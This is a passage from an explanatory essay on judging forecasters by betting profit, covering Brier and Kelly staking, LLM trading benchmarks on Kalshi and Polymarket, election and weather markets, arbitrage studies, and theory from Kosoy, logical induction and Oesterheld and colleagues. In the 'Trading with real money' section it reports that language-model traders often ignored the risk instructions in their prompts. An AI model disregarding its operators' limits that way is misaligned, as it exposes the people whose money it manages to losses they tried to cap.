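At λ = 1 this gives the model's actual −15.4. It is positive for λ between 0 and 0.52 and highest, at +2.2, when λ is about 0.26. Forecasts that moved about a quarter of the way from the price toward GPT-5.5's number would therefore have outscored the price.

For any forecaster, a profit on costless Brier bets means that some mixture of forecast and price would have scored better than the price alone, so the forecasts contained information that the price did not. GPT-5.4 made no profit, and no mixture would have helped. But the best λ is known only afterward, so a bettor has to estimate it from earlier questions.

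The last two columns show how much of the return came from betting more when forecast and price were far apart. The assumption that orders never move the price is least safe when that gap is large. In an earlier batch of data, Gemini 3 gave a probability of 0.22 that Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026, while "yes" cost $0.98 and "no" cost $0.05. The simulated "no" bet returned 1,900%. But Gemini 3 had flagged that market prices implied a higher probability of more than three inches than of more than two, which is impossible. Such prices may be old offers for only a few contracts.

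A few such bets can dominate a result. When the two most cautious models in that batch differed from the market price by at least 90 points, they were right only 2.9% of the time, yet those bets returned 76% overall.

### The same forecasts under different staking rules

*Beyond Forecasting* tests the staking rule on its own. It introduces Raven-Agent, a trading agent for Polymarket, and replays the agent's archived forecasts under five staking rules, with the same probabilities, prices and dates each time.

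| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with dollars in proportion to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 if the edge is above five points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass the agent's risk checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly on trades that pass the risk checks | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

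The last two rows contain the same 42 trades, so stake size alone turned a small loss into a gain. This may be because Kelly staking divides the edge by 1 − q, so for the same edge it puts four times as much money on a contract at $0.80 as on one at $0.20. The second rule gives both the same amount, and it did badly because some of the agent's largest edges were confident mistakes.

The second rule resembles the Brier bet, but the Brier bet makes the number of contracts proportional to the edge, so it spends less on cheap contracts. The 55.5% loss here is therefore compatible with the profits Gu and colleagues found.

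The 15.9% return is a misleading guide to the forecasts, which were poor. Their average Brier penalty on settled questions was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.50 every time. Even the trades that passed the risk checks had a penalty of 0.258.

The sample is also small, and it includes open positions valued at current prices. The paper's 95% interval for the best rule is 3.8% to 30.0%, but this comes from resampling the trades as if they were independent and isn't adjusted for the comparison of five rules. Adding 90 trades from an earlier deployment gives a return of 5.9% at $10 per trade, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%.

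Gu and colleagues also compared the Brier bet with full Kelly staking. Their reported differences imply that Kelly lost the whole bankroll for 17 of the 18 models and made more than 1,200% for the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. They blame Kelly's sensitivity to badly calibrated forecasts. That sensitivity is real, but their formula may have made the result worse. For a forecast p and a price q, the printed formula stakes |p − q|/(1 − q) of the bankroll whether the bettor is buying or selling, and the simulation borrows money if this exceeds 1. A Kelly seller should risk (q − p)/q, which never exceeds 1. With a forecast of 0.50 and a price of $0.90, the printed formula stakes four times the bankroll, while the correct stake is 44%. If the simulation used the formula as printed, it was not a fair test of Kelly staking.

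Training can cause the same mismatch between forecasts and profits. *Beyond Forecasting* describes a 2025 experiment in which Jang, Kim and Zhang used reinforcement learning to make a language model's predictions correct more often, and traded on them with a fixed rule. Accuracy improved while returns got worse, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%. The training rewarded each correct prediction equally, however much money it would have made. On a prediction market, a model could earn that reward by always choosing the favorite, which is profitable only if favorites are underpriced.

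### Trading with real money

In Prediction Arena, a 2026 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. According to *Foresight Arena*, all six lost money, between 16% and 30.8% of their stake. Losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1%.

The models chose their own markets, stakes and timing. *Beyond Forecasting* reports that they often ignored the risk instructions in their prompts, and that the only limits that worked were those enforced by the software, such as a cap of 15% of the bankroll per market. The losses show that the models traded badly under those conditions, but not that their probabilities were worse than the prices. The large difference in results between the two exchanges suggests that something besides forecasting mattered. Results from six models trading on the same exchange over the same weeks are also far from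 independent.

Gu and colleagues ran a smaller live test with a fixed staking rule. For 26 days in April and May 2026, an agent based on Gemini 3 traded $200 on Kalshi. Every two hours it updated its forecasts and adjusted its positions toward the current Brier bet. It considered only markets that closed in two to 14 days, and stopped trading three hours before an event was decided.

| Result of the live test | |
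|---|---|
| Forecasts | 1,605 |
| Orders placed | 396 |
| Orders filled | 236, in 129 markets |
| Fees | $26.31 |
| Final bankroll | $360.67 |
| Return | +80.33% |
| Return without the three best and three worst trades | +24.2% |

If both returns are relative to the initial $200, those six trades together produced about 70% of the profit. The return is still positive without them, so the result did not depend entirely on a few lucky bets, but 26 days is a short period. Gu and colleagues say that they were testing whether the method could survive real trading costs and that the test cannot establish a reliable advantage. One of them works for Kalshi's research division. They also excluded one market about which AI model would rank first in April, because its rules didn't specify a ranking.

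One of the agent's trades shows where such a profit can come from. A contract paid out if the US president signed at least one executive order between April 19 and 25. Many news stories covered a recent order, and "yes" cost $0.66. The agent had roughly agreed with the market in eight earlier forecasts. It then noticed that the president had signed that order on April 18, a day too early to count, and cut its forecast for "yes" to 0.31. It bought "no" at $0.37 and made $19.23 on the market overall. The agent profited from information it got by checking the order's date against the contract's rules, but this is little evidence that it can predict politics.

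The breakdown of the profit also differs from that in the simulations. Gu and colleagues attribute about 72 points of the 80% return to the score gap and only 8 to the divergence, so the agent was more accurate than the price, as well as profitable, on the markets where it had the most money at stake.

Raven-Agent's developers also report a live profit of $53.92 over 20 predictions on Polymarket. The agent still had $251.01 in open positions at the time, so part of the profit could change before settlement.

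### Election models and weather forecasts

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, an October 2026 working paper by Crane and Strumpf, runs a similar test on statistical models. It simulates traders who each believed a particular forecast of the 2024 US elections. Each day, the trader bought one Kalshi contract per contest, on the side to which the forecast gave a higher probability than the price did. The table shows profit per dollar staked, before fees.

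| Forecast followed | Presidency, national | Seven battleground states | Senate | House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | −$0.92 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | −$0.92 | −$0.83 | +$0.05 | +$0.58 |
| The Economist | −$1.00 | −$0.50 | −$0.07 | – |
| Polymarket's price | +$0.73 | +$0.49 | +$0.05 | $0.00 |

The first three rows are models based on polls. In the national race, they put Donald Trump's chance of winning at about 50%, while the price of his contract on Kalshi averaged about $0.57. The models' followers therefore mostly bought contracts on Kamala Harris and lost nearly everything.

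The losses of 92% and 100% are much weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because thirty daily bets on one election are almost the same bet. If Harris's true chance had been exactly 50%, buying her contract at $0.43 would have had an expected profit of $0.07 and still lost the whole stake half the time. The battleground states add little evidence, since Trump won all seven and their results were closely linked. The paper's Brier scores for the national race have the same weakness, because with one outcome they mainly rank forecasters by the probability they gave to the winner.

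Polymarket's 73 cents also shows that a profit on one event can reveal little. Its price for Trump was higher than Kalshi's, so anyone who followed it bought the winner. During those weeks, one trader with several accounts reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket. The paper does not estimate how much this raised the price, but anyone who followed the price would have profited from any increase.

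FiveThirtyEight did beat Kalshi in the House races, on both profit and Brier score. The 24 district contracts opened only six days before the election and attracted $236,000 in total, compared with $10 million for the Senate. A good model may be most likely to beat the market when few people are trading, but it would be difficult to invest much in such markets.

The paper also recounts an earlier test by Crane and Vinson on the 2020 elections. Someone who traded on FiveThirtyEight's probabilities at the exchange PredictIt would have profited only on contracts that were almost certain to pay. PredictIt's fees and limits on position size kept the prices of those contracts below $1, so they looked underpriced when the model gave a probability of 99%. PredictIt's prices did better than the model where the result was in doubt.

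Weather markets provide far more outcomes. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, compares public forecasts with Kalshi prices for seven American cities over 7,590 city-days. Each market is a set of contracts on temperature ranges, and Crosier uses their prices to calculate the expected high. An hour after trading opened the day before, this figure had a typical error of 2.44°F, compared with 2.70°F for the best public forecast, the National Weather Service's National Blend of Models.

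The market's lead was much smaller, about 3%, against a weighted combination of six public forecasts. Traders could read all six before betting, so much of the market's advantage over any single forecast may come from combining them. Prices also moved very little when a new National Blend forecast came out, while the forecast tended to move toward the price. Someone who bet on the public forecast whenever it disagreed with the market would probably have been using information that traders already had.

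However, Crosier did not simulate bets, and a less accurate forecast can still be profitable, as GPT-5.5's was. The relevant test would be whether the gap between the public forecast and the price predicts the price's error. Traders could also get the average temperature right and still misprice individual contracts, for example by underestimating the chance of an unusually hot day.

### Profit as a measure of skill

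*From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a simulated $100,000 portfolio based on the company FutureSearch's AI forecasts for Kalshi markets. FutureSearch argues for judging forecasts by profit because "the portfolio goes up if our forecasts are better than the market". A forecaster who copies the market price earns nothing this way, and nobody gets credit for easy questions.

On February 26, 2026, FutureSearch's rules selected 24 positions from 153 markets and gave each an equal share of the money. Only about half the money could be invested, because many order books were too thin. Only $60 went into the position with the largest disagreement, 39 points on the number of SpaceX launches that month. Four positions worth about $15,700, nearly a third of the invested money, would all have gained if Jasmine Crockett had won the Democratic nomination for a Texas Senate seat. FutureSearch hoped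 for a clear signal within a month or two, but the result over that period would depend heavily on that race.

*Foresight Arena* argues against using profit at all. Profit depends on a trader's forecasts, but also on stake sizes, the timing of trades, and price movements between them. A benchmark of a model's knowledge of the world should therefore record one probability per question and score it. Scores can also be broken down to show why a model did well or badly, which profits alone cannot show. In *Foresight Arena*'s own test, Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better than the market price because it separated likely events from unlikely ones more sharply, although its probabilities were less well calibrated.

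An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports part of this argument. They created four artificial forecasters that had identical Brier scores on the same 27,516 markets but disagreed with the market price in different ways. The Brier bet lost between 30% and 77% when all four scored worse than the market by the same amount, and gained between 38% and 49% when they scored better by that amount. In every case, the bet made money if the forecaster outscored the market and lost money if it underperformed, but the size of the gain or loss depended on how the forecaster disagreed with the price.

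Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, go further and prove that a trader can make systematic profits with a model much less accurate than the price. They start from the fact that a bookmaker has to offer a price on every match, while a bettor can choose which offers to accept. The bettor therefore only needs to bet more when the bookmaker is wrong, not to estimate the true probability more accurately than the bookmaker does.

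The Brier bet gives a short version of the argument. Let m be the error of the price and e the error of the forecast, both measured from the true probability. The position is 2(e − m) contracts, and each contract is worth −m more than it costs. The expected profit is the product of the two:

2m² − 2em

If the two errors are unrelated, the second term averages out to zero over many questions. The bettor's average profit is then twice the average squared error of the price, regardless of the size of the forecast's own error. Suppose the price is always five points off and the forecast 15 points off, in unrelated directions. The forecast's Brier penalty is on average 0.02 worse than the price's, but the bettor makes an average of 0.005 per question. If the forecast instead always errs in the same direction as the price, so that e = 3m, the bettor loses an average of 0.01 per question.

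The profit also depends on the staking rule. If the bettor with unrelated errors always traded one contract, the average profit would be zero, because the large error in the forecast would decide the side every time. The Brier bet makes money because the gap between the forecast and the price is wider when their errors point in opposite directions, so the bettor holds more contracts when the trade is good.

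Hubáček and Šír conclude that a model meant for betting should be trained to make its errors less correlated with the market's, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate. They report that this worked on real market data. But the advantage can be small, and they leave the bookmaker's margin out of most of their theory. In the example above, the bettor holds 0.3 contracts on average, so a profit of 0.005 is about 1.7 cents per contract, slightly less than Kalshi's standard fee of 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract.

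This result weakens the claim that profit proves a forecast is more accurate than the price, but it supports a more modest case for profit. A forecast with unrelated errors contains information that the market lacks, so combining it with the price in the right proportions would give a better forecast than either one. A benchmark based only on the score gap would have rejected that forecast as worse than the market.

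Profit also depends on whether a bettor could have used the forecast in time. *Foresight Arena* compares models with the midpoint price at the deadline for submitting forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had its largest advantage on cryptocurrency questions, where the paper attributes the models' success to news from the last ten minutes that the midpoint did not yet fully reflect. Using that news improves a model's score, but it makes money only if someone is still willing to sell at the old price.

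Either measure needs many questions. *Foresight Arena* calculates that about 350 questions give an 80% chance of detecting an average score gap of 0.02 at the 5% significance level. This assumes that events are close to even chances and that forecasts differ from prices by about 15 points. A gap of 0.01 takes about 1,400. In the paper's live test between January and April 2026, five language models each answered about 350 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a score gap of 0.0049 and a standard error of 0.0036. Detecting an advantage that small would take about 5,800 questions.

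Under the same assumptions, a profit on costless Brier bets can be easier to detect. The divergence is known before the outcome, so adding it to the score gap raises the average without adding noise. A score gap of 0.02 then comes with an average profit of 0.0425, which takes about 77 questions to detect. The bettor needs fewer questions because a profit supports a weaker claim, that the forecasts contain some information the price lacks, whether or not they are more accurate. For the forecaster whose errors were three times the size of the market's, even that claim would take about 6,000 questions to establish.

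## Theories that predict only some things, and traders that predict nothing

The Kelly stake and the proper bet both start from a single probability for the contract, but most theories don't supply one for most questions. Conservation of energy has consequences for every engine and collision, but it doesn't give the half-life of tritium, and nobody considers that a flaw in the theory.

### Why a Bayesian has to fill the gaps

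A Bayesian compares hypotheses by how probable each made the data. Every hypothesis therefore needs a probability for everything observed, including things the underlying theory does not cover. The Bayesian has to fill these gaps with assumptions, which then count for or against the theory.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a stream of zeros and ones in which every second bit copies the one before it. The copying theory doesn't predict the first bit of each pair, so suppose a Bayesian models that bit as a fair coin flip. A rival hypothesis treats all bits as independent, each with a 0.9 chance of being a one. Suppose also that the copying is perfect and that 90 of the first 100 pairs are ones. The fair-coin version of the copying theory gives this record a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰. The rival gives it 0.81⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, which is about 74 times higher.

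If the two hypotheses started with equal probability, the Bayesian is now nearly sure of the rival. The copying theory lost because of the coin, which was not part of the theory. When the next pair starts with a zero, the Bayesian gives a probability of about 0.84 that a one comes second, even though the copying theory has been right all 100 times.

A bettor who trusts only the copying theory can ignore the first bit of each pair and bet on the second. After a zero, the bettor makes money every time by selling a contract on a one for $0.84.

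The Bayesian could handle this case by adding a hypothesis that combines copying with a 0.9 chance of a one. But the first bits might follow a rule too complicated for the forecaster to represent. The standard guarantee for Bayesian learning assumes that the true process is among the hypotheses, and Kosoy objects that this usually requires the world to be simpler than the forecaster.

### Betting on a range

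A theory may imply only that the chance of the interest-rate cut lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who relies on it should buy if the price is below $0.60, sell if it is above $0.80, and otherwise not trade.

| Price | Trade | Expected profit if 0.60 is true | Expected profit if 0.80 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Buy one contract | +$0.10 | +$0.30 |
| $0.70 | Buy one contract | −$0.10 | +$0.10 |
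| $0.70 | Sell one contract | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| $0.90 | Sell one contract | +$0.30 | +$0.10 |

At $0.50 and $0.90, the bettor has an edge wherever in the theory's range the true probability lies. At $0.70, either buying or selling could be a bad trade, and the bettor can't tell which from the theory. Spreads and fees create a similar band of prices at which no trade pays, but a bettor can escape those costs by finding a cheaper exchange. The theory's range is the same on every exchange, and trading costs further widen the band of prices at which the bettor has no reliable edge.

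A cautious bettor with a range of probabilities can choose the stake with the highest worst-case growth rate. For a buyer, the worst case is the bottom of the range, so at a price of $0.50 the bettor would use the Kelly stake for 0.60, which is 20% of the bankroll. The growth rate is then 0.020 per bet if the true probability is 0.60 and 0.101 if it is 0.80. A bettor who used the midpoint, 0.70, would stake 40% and slowly lose money if the true probability were 0.60.

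Abstaining protects a theory from losses, but a theory that never leads to a bet is useless for guiding bets. For example, a theory that allows every probability from 0 to 1 can't lose, because no price falls outside its range.

### Incomplete models as gamblers

Kosoy generalizes a range to an incomplete model, a convex set of probability distributions over sequences of observations. The set contains every distribution that fits the theory, and convex means that any mixture of its members is also in the set. The copying theory is one example. Another, for observations between 0 and 3, contains all the distributions under which the next observation is odd. A third contains all the distributions that give each of three outcomes a probability of at least 0.1, as happens when a faulty sensor reports at random 30% of the time.

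Including the mixtures rules out no profitable bets, since a bet with a positive expected profit under two distributions also has one under any mixture of them. For example, a theory might predict that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, without specifying which. One mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5, so a bet on or against heads at $0.50 has zero expected profit under that mixture, and the bettor doesn't trade. But two tosses match with probability 0.68 under either bias, and so under every mixture, which makes a contract that pays $1 on a match worth buying at any price below $0.68.

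Kosoy turns each model into a gambler that bets against a forecaster at prices equal to the forecaster's probabilities. In the faulty-sensor example, suppose the forecaster gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.02, 0.48 and 0.50. The gambler buys contracts on the first outcome for $0.02 each. Each contract has an expected value of at least $0.10 under every distribution in the model, so the gambler expects a profit however the remaining probability is split between the other two outcomes.

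Such a bet exists whenever the forecast falls clearly outside the model. The forecast is a point and the model is a convex region, so a flat surface separates them, and the coefficients of its equation are the numbers of contracts to hold. Let r be the distance from the forecast to the model and ε a small tolerance. The gambler bets nothing when r is at most ε. When r is larger, the size of the bet is at most r − ε, and its expected profit is at least ½(r − ε)r under every distribution in the model, although a single bet can still lose.

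The gambler also has to avoid tying up too much money at once. In Kosoy's construction, the gambler makes a new bet only when the best and worst possible totals from earlier bets are no more than one unit apart.

The forecaster chooses probabilities at which the gamblers as a group can't profit, whatever happens next. The gamblers' budgets limit their combined losses, so no single gambler can win an unlimited amount from the rest. But a gambler with a true model would win an unlimited amount if the forecast stayed more than ε away from that model, because they would keep finding favorable bets. The forecast therefore has to move to within ε of the model, and adding gamblers with ever smaller tolerances closes the remaining gap.

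Kosoy's theorem shows that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that the true process satisfies, even if it satisfies several at once. In the copying example, the probability the forecaster assigns to the second bit of each pair matching the first approaches one, even if an adversary picks the first bits after seeing the forecasts.

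The theorem sets no deadline for this. It also guarantees less than Bayesian learning does when the true process is among the Bayesian's hypotheses. A Bayesian who has learned such a process can rely on forecasts arbitrarily far ahead. Kosoy's forecaster depends on a measure of distance, chosen in advance, that in effect sets how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable. If the true chance of a cut is 0.59, the theory with the range from 0.6 to 0.8 is false, so the theorem gives no guarantee about it.

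Sleeping experts, a related method in machine learning, already allowed forecasters to skip some rounds. It can handle the copying theory when only the next bit matters. Incomplete models go further because they can also make a partial prediction about a single observation, as the theory of odd numbers does.

### Which gamblers are tractable

The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which gives no quick way to find the forecast. Finding a fixed point is generally computationally hard, even with a modest number of gamblers, but it is much easier when the gamblers bet in a particular way.

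Suppose the bettor with the range from 0.6 to 0.8 makes a Brier bet toward the end of the range nearest the price q. It holds 2(0.60 − q) contracts when q is below the range, 2(0.80 − q), which is negative, when q is above it, and none when q is inside it. This position is minus the slope of the squared distance from q to the range. If several bettors trade this way, their combined position is minus the slope of the sum of their squared distances. That sum is convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum, and the bettors' positions cancel out there.

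If a second bettor with the same budget has a range of 0.3 to 0.5, their orders cancel at a price of $0.55. If the first bettor trades three times as heavily, the orders cancel at $0.575. If the ranges overlapped, neither bettor would trade at any price in the overlap.

Computers routinely find the lowest point of a convex function. Extending the method to Kosoy's full setting is harder, because the distance in the theorem has sharp corners that would first need smoothing, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The approach looks promising there but is a sketch rather than a proved algorithm.

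### Profit from inconsistent prices

A bettor can also make money without a theory about the event. In logical induction, a trader is a daily strategy for turning past and present prices into orders. The original paper on logical induction includes a trader that compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of its double negation, "not not φ". The two sentences are always true or false together, so their prices should match.

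If φ is priced δ below its double negation, ¬¬φ, the trader buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of ¬¬φ. If φ is priced higher, the trader does the reverse. With φ at $0.40 and ¬¬φ at $0.45, the trader buys 0.05 shares of φ, sells 0.05 shares of ¬¬φ, and immediately gains 0.05 × $0.05 = $0.0025. The payoffs of the two positions cancel whichever way φ turns out. The position grows with the gap, as in a Brier bet, but the gap is between two prices rather than between a forecast and a price. Logical induction requires orders to vary continuously with prices, so the trader can't always trade a full share, because its order would jump from buying to selling when the gap changed sign.

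The trader's total profit is the sum of δ² over all days. A constant gap of five cents would yield a dollar every 400 days forever, with no risk of loss. In a logical inductor this sum has to stay finite, so the gap shrinks to zero. The trader doesn't make either price more accurate, though. If both prices were $0.40 for a plainly true sentence, it would not trade.

### Linked contracts on Polymarket

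Real exchanges have the same kind of inconsistency. If exactly one of several candidates must win, one "yes" contract on each will pay $1 in total, so buying the set for less than $1 guarantees a profit. Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched for such cases in Polymarket questions that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. They found at least one apparent opportunity in 7,051 of about 17,200 "yes"/"no" pairs, and in 662 of 1,578 questions with several outcomes. They estimated that traders had made about $40 million from these opportunities. The most successful account made $2 million from about 4,000 trades.

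*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) counted only profits that could be traced to a specific way of cashing in. The total for the same year was $291,424.

| Prices that should agree | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one outcome | $10.6 million | Excluded |
| All outcomes of one question | $29.0 million | $0.29 million |
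| Different questions with a logical link | $0.1 million | Not covered |

Most of the hundredfold difference in the second row comes from how each paper defines a single trade. Saguillo and colleagues group all of an account's purchases within 950 blockchain blocks, which they put at about an hour but is closer to half an hour at two seconds a block. If someone buys "yes" at $0.45, sees the price jump on news and then buys "no" at $0.40, they lock in 15 cents, and the method would count it as arbitrage. But they held an ordinary bet between the two purchases, and the profit may have come from a good forecast. The method also counts trades that leave out unlikely outcomes, which is cheaper but not free of risk. Gebele and colleagues require a complete set within ten minutes, or a conversion of contracts within about ten seconds of buying them. Their figure may miss some slower arbitrage, but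 it is the better estimate of what traders earned without betting on an outcome.

They had another reason to exclude the first row. On Polymarket, an offer to buy "yes" at $0.40 is also an offer to sell "no" at $0.60, so "yes" and "no" share one order book. Gebele and colleagues compared the two sides across 308 million messages over a week in May 2026 and found 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to errors in the data feed.

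The conversion is a Polymarket feature that lets some arbitrageurs collect their money without waiting for settlement. With three candidates, "no" on A and "no" on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. That equals $1 in cash plus a "yes" on C, and Polymarket will exchange the two "no" contracts for the cash and the "yes" at any time. If the "no" contracts cost $0.55 and $0.70 and a "yes" on C sells for $0.30, a trader pays $1.25 and receives $1.30 within seconds.

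Polymarket offers no exchange in the other direction. When "yes" contracts are too cheap, a trader has to buy the full set and hold it until the question settles. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which "yes" contracts were too cheap, and only 36 of the kind that conversion can correct. More than half of the episodes whose length they examined lasted at least 50 minutes. This fits the earlier point about tied-up capital, since a set that costs $0.97 and settles in a year returns 3.1%, less than a bond that yields 4%. The trader in a logical inductor doesn't have this problem because its money has no other use.

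Links between separate questions are harder to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model examine 46,360 pairs of questions about the 2024 US election. An automatic check of its answers left 374 candidate pairs, of which the researchers confirmed 13 by hand. An arbitrageur has to know exactly what each contract means, but doesn't have to know who will win.

Every basketball game allows the same simple link between two contracts. One pays $1 if team A wins, and the other pays $1 unless A wins by two points or more. At least one must pay, and both do if A wins by exactly one. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, checked such pairs in 173 games and found 290 episodes in which the two contracts together cost less than $1. Both contracts paid in none of the pairs. The median return was about 1%, and the median episode lasted 16 seconds. In three-quarters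 of the episodes, the order book limited the trade to an average of about 15 contracts, for a profit of perhaps 15 cents.

Even that profit is not entirely safe, because the trader has to fill two orders. If the second price moves after the first order fills, the trader is left with a bet on a basketball game and no forecast to support it. Fees can also exceed the profit. At the rate Polymarket charged on sports in late 2026, the fee for buying two contracts near $0.50 is 2.5 cents, which is more than the typical gain. But most episodes came in the last minutes of play, when prices are often near $0 or $1 and fees are lower.

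### Paying for the right to act

A theory can profit in a market wherever it gives grounds to think a price is wrong. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that repeatedly chooses among a few options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision. It needs no probabilities for anything else, and it can promise zero on decisions outside its subject.

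For each decision, the hypotheses bid in an auction. Each bids the reward it promises, but never more than its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and the winner pays its promise and collects the reward. The stake needs no separate rule, because a hypothesis that promises 0.60 has to put up 0.60.

One of the paper's examples uses distant binary digits of π, which nobody knows how to predict without calculating them. The agent can take the digit as its reward, 0 or 1, or a sure reward that varies from round to round. If the sure reward is 0.55, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.60 wins the auction, but it pays 0.60 each time for a reward that averages 0.50. If it starts with 2 units of wealth, it will run out after about 20 rounds. A hypothesis that recommends the sure reward and promises 0.55 gets back exactly what it pays, so it never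 runs out. When the sure reward is 0.45, a hypothesis that promises 0.49 for the digit outbids the one recommending the sure reward and gains 0.01 per round on average. The agent ends up taking the digit when the sure reward is below 0.5 and the sure reward when it is above 0.5.

A good hypothesis might go broke through bad luck, so each one also receives a small allowance. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that goes broke can eventually bet again, but the average amount paid out per round falls to zero. Over a million rounds, the first hypothesis on the list would receive about 14 units, enough to cover roughly 140 tests that lose 0.10 each, which is a negligible loss for the agent.

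Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it, and the hypothesis's losses in those tests must grow without limit. The auction produces such an agent and needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option with a guaranteed reward in each round, its average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average guarantee. The same holds for options whose rewards are effectively random, with the mean in place of the guarantee. Like Kosoy's theorem, these results describe the long run and give no bound on how long the agent takes to reach these averages.

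The auction also avoids a problem that a prediction market would have, which is that a contract on what an option would have paid can't settle if the agent chooses something else. In the auction, only the winner has money at risk, and the agent always observes the winner's reward. This matters most when the reward depends on the agent itself. In another of the paper's examples, one option pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first, and nothing otherwise. The agent gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, even though anyone who expects it to take the first can argue that the second is worth 1. A hypothesis that recommends the second option therefore loses its whole bid at every test, and the agent learns to take the 0.5.

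The tradeoff is that the auction has no arbitrageurs. Hypotheses earn money only from rewards, so none can profit merely from a contradiction between two of the agent's estimates. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether modifying their conditions would make the estimates as consistent as a logical inductor's prices.

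## Which forecasters gain wealth, and what their wealth means

In the auction, a hypothesis that repeatedly overpromises eventually runs out of money. A prediction market can also move money from worse forecasters to better ones. If every trader is a Kelly bettor, we can calculate exactly how much money moves and how this changes the price.

### A market of Kelly bettors

Let trader i have wealth wᵢ and forecast pᵢ, with wealth measured in shares so that everyone's adds up to 1. At a price q, Kelly staking gives trader i a position of

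nᵢ = wᵢ(pᵢ − q)/(q(1 − q))

contracts, which is negative for a seller. Every purchase needs a seller, so the market clears at the price where the positions add up to zero. The factor q(1 − q) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves Σwᵢ(pᵢ − q) = 0. The wealth shares add up to 1, so

q = Σwᵢpᵢ

The price is therefore the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this for traders who pay no fees, ignore their own effect on the price and do not change their forecasts when they see the price.

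As with any Kelly bet, trader i's wealth wᵢ becomes wᵢpᵢ/q if the event happens and wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − q) if it does not.

Bayes' rule gives the same wealth shares. Suppose an observer thinks exactly one trader has the right forecast, and assigns probability wᵢ to it being trader i. The observer's probability for the event is then Σwᵢpᵢ, which equals the price q. After the event happens, the observer's probability for trader i is wᵢpᵢ/q, which equals that trader's new share of the wealth.

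For example, suppose A has $60 and a forecast of 0.70, and B has $40 and a forecast of 0.40. The price is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.58.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Position at $0.58 | +29.56 | −29.56 |
| Money at risk | $17.14 | $12.41 |
| Wealth after "yes" | $72.41 | $27.59 |
| Wealth after "no" | $42.86 | $57.14 |

If both traders repeat their forecasts on the next question, the price will still move, to about $0.617 after a "yes" and $0.529 after a "no".

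The price cancels out when we compare two Kelly bettors. If A's forecast was 0.70 and B's was 0.40, a "yes" multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 0.70/0.40 = 1.75. This explains why Beygelzimer and colleagues found that Kelly bettors still divided their wealth according to Bayes' rule when other traders in the market used different strategies.

### Keeping up with the best forecaster

Let L be the total logarithmic penalty of the market price over a series of questions, and Lᵢ that of trader i. Multiplying the wealth updates together gives trader i a final share of wᵢe^(L − Lᵢ). Nobody can own more than all the wealth, so this is at most 1, and therefore

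L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

The market's total penalty can exceed that of any trader, including the best one, by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the trader's starting share of the wealth. This excess is called regret. For a trader who started with 1% of the wealth, the limit is 4.6, or less than 0.005 per question over a thousand questions. The limit holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chose to make the market perform badly. But if all the traders forecast badly, the market price can be just as bad.

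Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors on an event with a true probability of 0.50. The bettors started with equal wealth, and each kept a fixed, randomly chosen forecast. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the share of rounds so far in which the event had happened. After ten "yes" results in the first 15 rounds, the richest traders had forecasts near two-thirds. The distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior.

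Under fractional Kelly, trader i stakes a fraction λᵢ of the Kelly amount, and their weight in the price is proportional to λᵢwᵢ instead of wᵢ. If A stakes half the Kelly amount and B stakes all of it, A's $60 counts as $30, and the price falls from $0.58 to $0.529. In a simulation where everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more spread out than under Bayes' rule, and the price kept fluctuating. The price reflected recent outcomes more than old ones, as if each outcome lost about 4% of its weight every round.

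The regret bound also suggests a way to choose λ. The bettor makes full Kelly bets with half the bankroll and leaves the other half in cash, which in effect means accepting the market price as the forecast for that half. However the forecasts turn out, the bettor ends with at least half the original bankroll and at least half of what full Kelly would have produced. The overall fraction λ rises when the betting half gains money and falls when it loses money.

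### Using bankrolls to rank models

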